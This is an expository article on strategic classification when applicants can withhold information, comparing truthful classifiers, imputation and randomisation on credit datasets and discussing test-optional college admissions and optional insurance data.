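The main difficulty is the number of subsets. Twenty features have more than a million, so the engineer has to choose a few features or use only small subsets.

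### Logistic regression without negative weights

The third method can use all the features at once. It rescales them so that no value is below zero, counts a missing value as zero, and trains a logistic regression whose weights can't be negative. Hiding a value then never raises the score, so applicants, who want a high score, can't gain by withholding information. In spam filtering, the same limit on weights stopped senders, who want a low score, from gaining by adding words.

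After each training step, the algorithm sets any negative weight to zero. (The published pseudocode does the same to the constant, which would make the classifier accept everyone, so the constant has to be exempt.)

A feature that counts against applicants, such as the number of late payments, would get a weight of zero and so not affect the score. One solution is to replace it with a fixed maximum minus the number of late payments. An applicant who withholds the number then gets the same score as one with the maximum number. Another solution is to sort the values into bins and give each bin its own yes-or-no feature, which also lets the classifier give higher scores to values in the middle of a range.

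### Results on four credit datasets

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit applications from Australia, Germany, Poland and Taiwan. They balanced each dataset so that guessing would be right half the time, and removed 20% of the values at random to represent gaps that applicants did not choose. They then compared accuracy when applicants reported everything they had with accuracy when applicants hid whatever it helped them to hide.

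The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Where there are two figures, the second is for applicants who hide values. The truthful methods have only one because hiding doesn't help.

| Method | Features | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cut | 4 | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| Hill-climbing | 4 | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Non-negative weights | 4 | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
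| Gaps filled with averages | 4 | 79.6 → 79.1 | 66.3 → 58.0 | 71.4 → 66.0 | 67.0 → 61.8 |
| Separate model for each pattern of gaps | 4 | 80.8 → 54.5 | 63.1 → 50.8 | 67.0 → 51.1 | 66.5 → 59.0 |
| Minimum cut | All, in bins | 53.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Hill-climbing, small subsets | All, in bins | 78.2 | 62.0 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
| Non-negative weights | All, in bins | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| Gaps filled with averages | All, in bins | 80.9 → 72.3 | 65.9 → 55.4 | 78.3 → 50.3 | 69.7 → 50.1 |

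With four features, hill-climbing was the most reliable of the truthful methods. When those four features were binned, the other two did as well as hill-climbing, and the minimum cut's accuracy on the Polish data rose from 50.1% to 69.2%. When all the features were binned, non-negative weights did best on every dataset. This method was between 0.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than filling gaps with averages when applicants were honest, and between 8 and 27 points more accurate when they weren't.

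Filling gaps with averages sometimes worked almost as well as a truthful method, as with four features on the Australian and Polish data. The averages there happened to count against applicants, who therefore usually had no reason to hide anything.

Training a separate model for each pattern of missing values can suit a clinic, but it did very badly when applicants could choose what to hide. Each pattern gives applicants another chance of being accepted, so one badly trained model is enough to let many of them in. When no values in the Australian data were missing for other reasons, these models were right 86.1% of the time whether or not applicants could hide values, because they rejected any incomplete record. With 10% missing, hiding cut their accuracy from 82.7% to 54.3%. With half missing, accuracy under hiding was higher, at 66.0%, probably because each model had more incomplete records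 to learn from.

These experiments assume that applicants know the classifier and always hide whatever helps them most. The gaps that applicants didn't choose were random, and the training records contained no strategic hiding. A college that has let students choose whether to send scores can't assume that its old applications are free of strategic hiding. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open how to train on records from which applicants have already withheld information.

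### Applicants who really have nothing to report

In the admissions example, the best rule rejects students who took only the ACT and did well, although 60% of them deserve admission. These students have hidden nothing, but they are rejected because less qualified students could imitate them. Krishnaswamy and colleagues compare them to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. The researchers consider this partly unavoidable, since if the college admitted someone who reported nothing, anyone could get in by reporting nothing. The harm is greatest for groups whose members often have no value to report.

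*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) gives priority to the interests of people who withhold information. Its main example is a health insurer that offers customers an optional fitness app. Customers who decline it may be less fit on average, so an ordinary model learns to charge them more. The researchers found the same effect in their experiments. In a dataset on reoffending, where the number of previous offences was optional, a model that never used this number gave the favourable prediction to 51.2% of the people for whom it was missing. A model trained on all the features did so for only 32.9% of them. The second model also made fewer errors about these people, so knowing that the number was missing helped it predict reoffending, though the researchers had made whether the number was missing depend on the number itself.

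One remedy is to add a copy of each training record with the optional value removed, so that a missing value no longer reveals anything about the person. Suppose three customers with the same age and insurance plan cost the insurer $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000, and only the first two share fitness data. With an ordinary model, the insurer would quote the third customer $64,000. With the new method, it would quote $24,000, the average of all three.

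This method isn't truthful, because customers in poor health can pay less by withholding their data. If the first two customers pay exactly what they cost, the insurer collects $32,000 and pays out $72,000. Leemann and colleagues prove that the method is still the most accurate if everyone has the data, customers share it only when doing so doesn't raise their premium, and the insurer must charge those who don't share the average for people with the same basic details. When people withheld values this way in the reoffending data, the method's error rate was 40.9%, compared with 42.9% for a model that never used the optional feature and 36.7% for one that could learn from which values were missing.

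A lender that wants complete records and an insurer that must respect a customer's refusal therefore need different methods. Truthful classifiers give people a reason to disclose, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a disadvantage when the information is private.

### Applicants who don't know the rule

Real applicants often misjudge what to withhold. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, studied Dartmouth College when it didn't require test scores. High-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds sent their scores too rarely, even though reporting them raised the chance of admission from 2.9% to 10.2%. Dartmouth considered an applicant's background when judging scores, so a score below the college's average could still help.

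Dartmouth and some other colleges now require test scores again. EconoFact's *Did Dartmouth researchers find that a test optional policy reduced its admission* (2024) points out that the Dartmouth finding may not apply to other colleges.

A truthful classifier guarantees that reporting everything is the best choice, but applicants who don't know that may still hide a score and lose a place. The college therefore has to tell applicants to report everything, which is simple enough advice for everyone to follow. Under any other rule, good advice depends on the applicant's scores and on details of the classifier.

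### Does it help to keep the classifier secret?

A college might instead use the first rule from the table, keep it secret, and hope that nobody works out how to exploit it. Its error rate is 25% if no one hides a score and 30% if every student with a low SAT and a high ACT score hides the SAT score. This is lower than the truthful rule's 27.5% only if fewer than half of these students hide their SAT scores.

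People may quickly discover how a secret classifier makes its decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) simulates applicants who can alter their features at a cost and who tell each other which decisions they received. On a credit card fraud dataset, keeping a single classifier secret helped at first, but the advantage disappeared within about 100 shared decisions. Hiding a value is usually easier than altering one, so secrecy seems unlikely to help for longer against applicants who withhold values.

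Hiding the classifier can also make it harder for the decision-maker to learn. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) consider people who arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past classifiers because they can't see the current one. In some problems, this multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget old classifiers (a factor of 10 when γ = 0.9). In other problems, the factor is the largest number of different records that people can turn into the same report.

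Shao and colleagues' model allows any set of possible changes, so it includes hiding. The second factor could then be very large. With four features that each have ten possible values or are missing, a blank application could come from any of 14,641 records. Shao and colleagues prove that some problems are this bad, but they don't prove that hiding features is one of them. They also assume that some classifier would make no mistakes once people had responded to it, which isn't true in the admissions example. The second factor can appear even when the classifier is public, if people who can't get accepted change their records anyway. A college would face a similar problem if rejected students hid scores for no reason, because it would have less to learn from.

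Geary and Gouk instead recommend announcing two classifiers and picking one at random for each applicant, who then can't be sure which one to prepare for. In tests with decision trees on three datasets, this raised accuracy over the best single tree by as much as 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on the dataset, when altering features was neither very easy nor very hard.

The benefit of a lottery doesn't carry over to hiding if applicants can hide features without penalty and know the odds, and the college can use any rule. Under a lottery, each applicant chooses the report with the best chance of acceptance. The college could instead fix a cutoff and accept everyone whose best chance is at least that high. Any cutoff gives a truthful rule, and the average error over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 equals the lottery's error, so at least one of these rules does as well as the lottery. For instance,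 if the college gives students who report only a high ACT score a 50% chance of admission, the error rate is 28.75%, compared with 27.5% for the truthful rule. A lottery could still help a college that restricts itself to simple classifiers.

Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, study partial disclosure, where the decision-maker publishes a set of classifiers without revealing which one it will use. They assume that people are cautious and alter their features only if every classifier in the set would then accept them. In an artificial problem, a single public classifier designed for strategic users was 88.4% accurate, and publishing a set of three raised this to 99.2%. In other tests, accuracy was usually highest with a moderate amount of ambiguity.

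This works because people won't spend money or effort on a change that might not get them accepted. But the same uncertainty won't stop a student with a low SAT score and a high ACT score from withholding the SAT score. Reporting both would lead to rejection, so the student loses nothing by withholding one.
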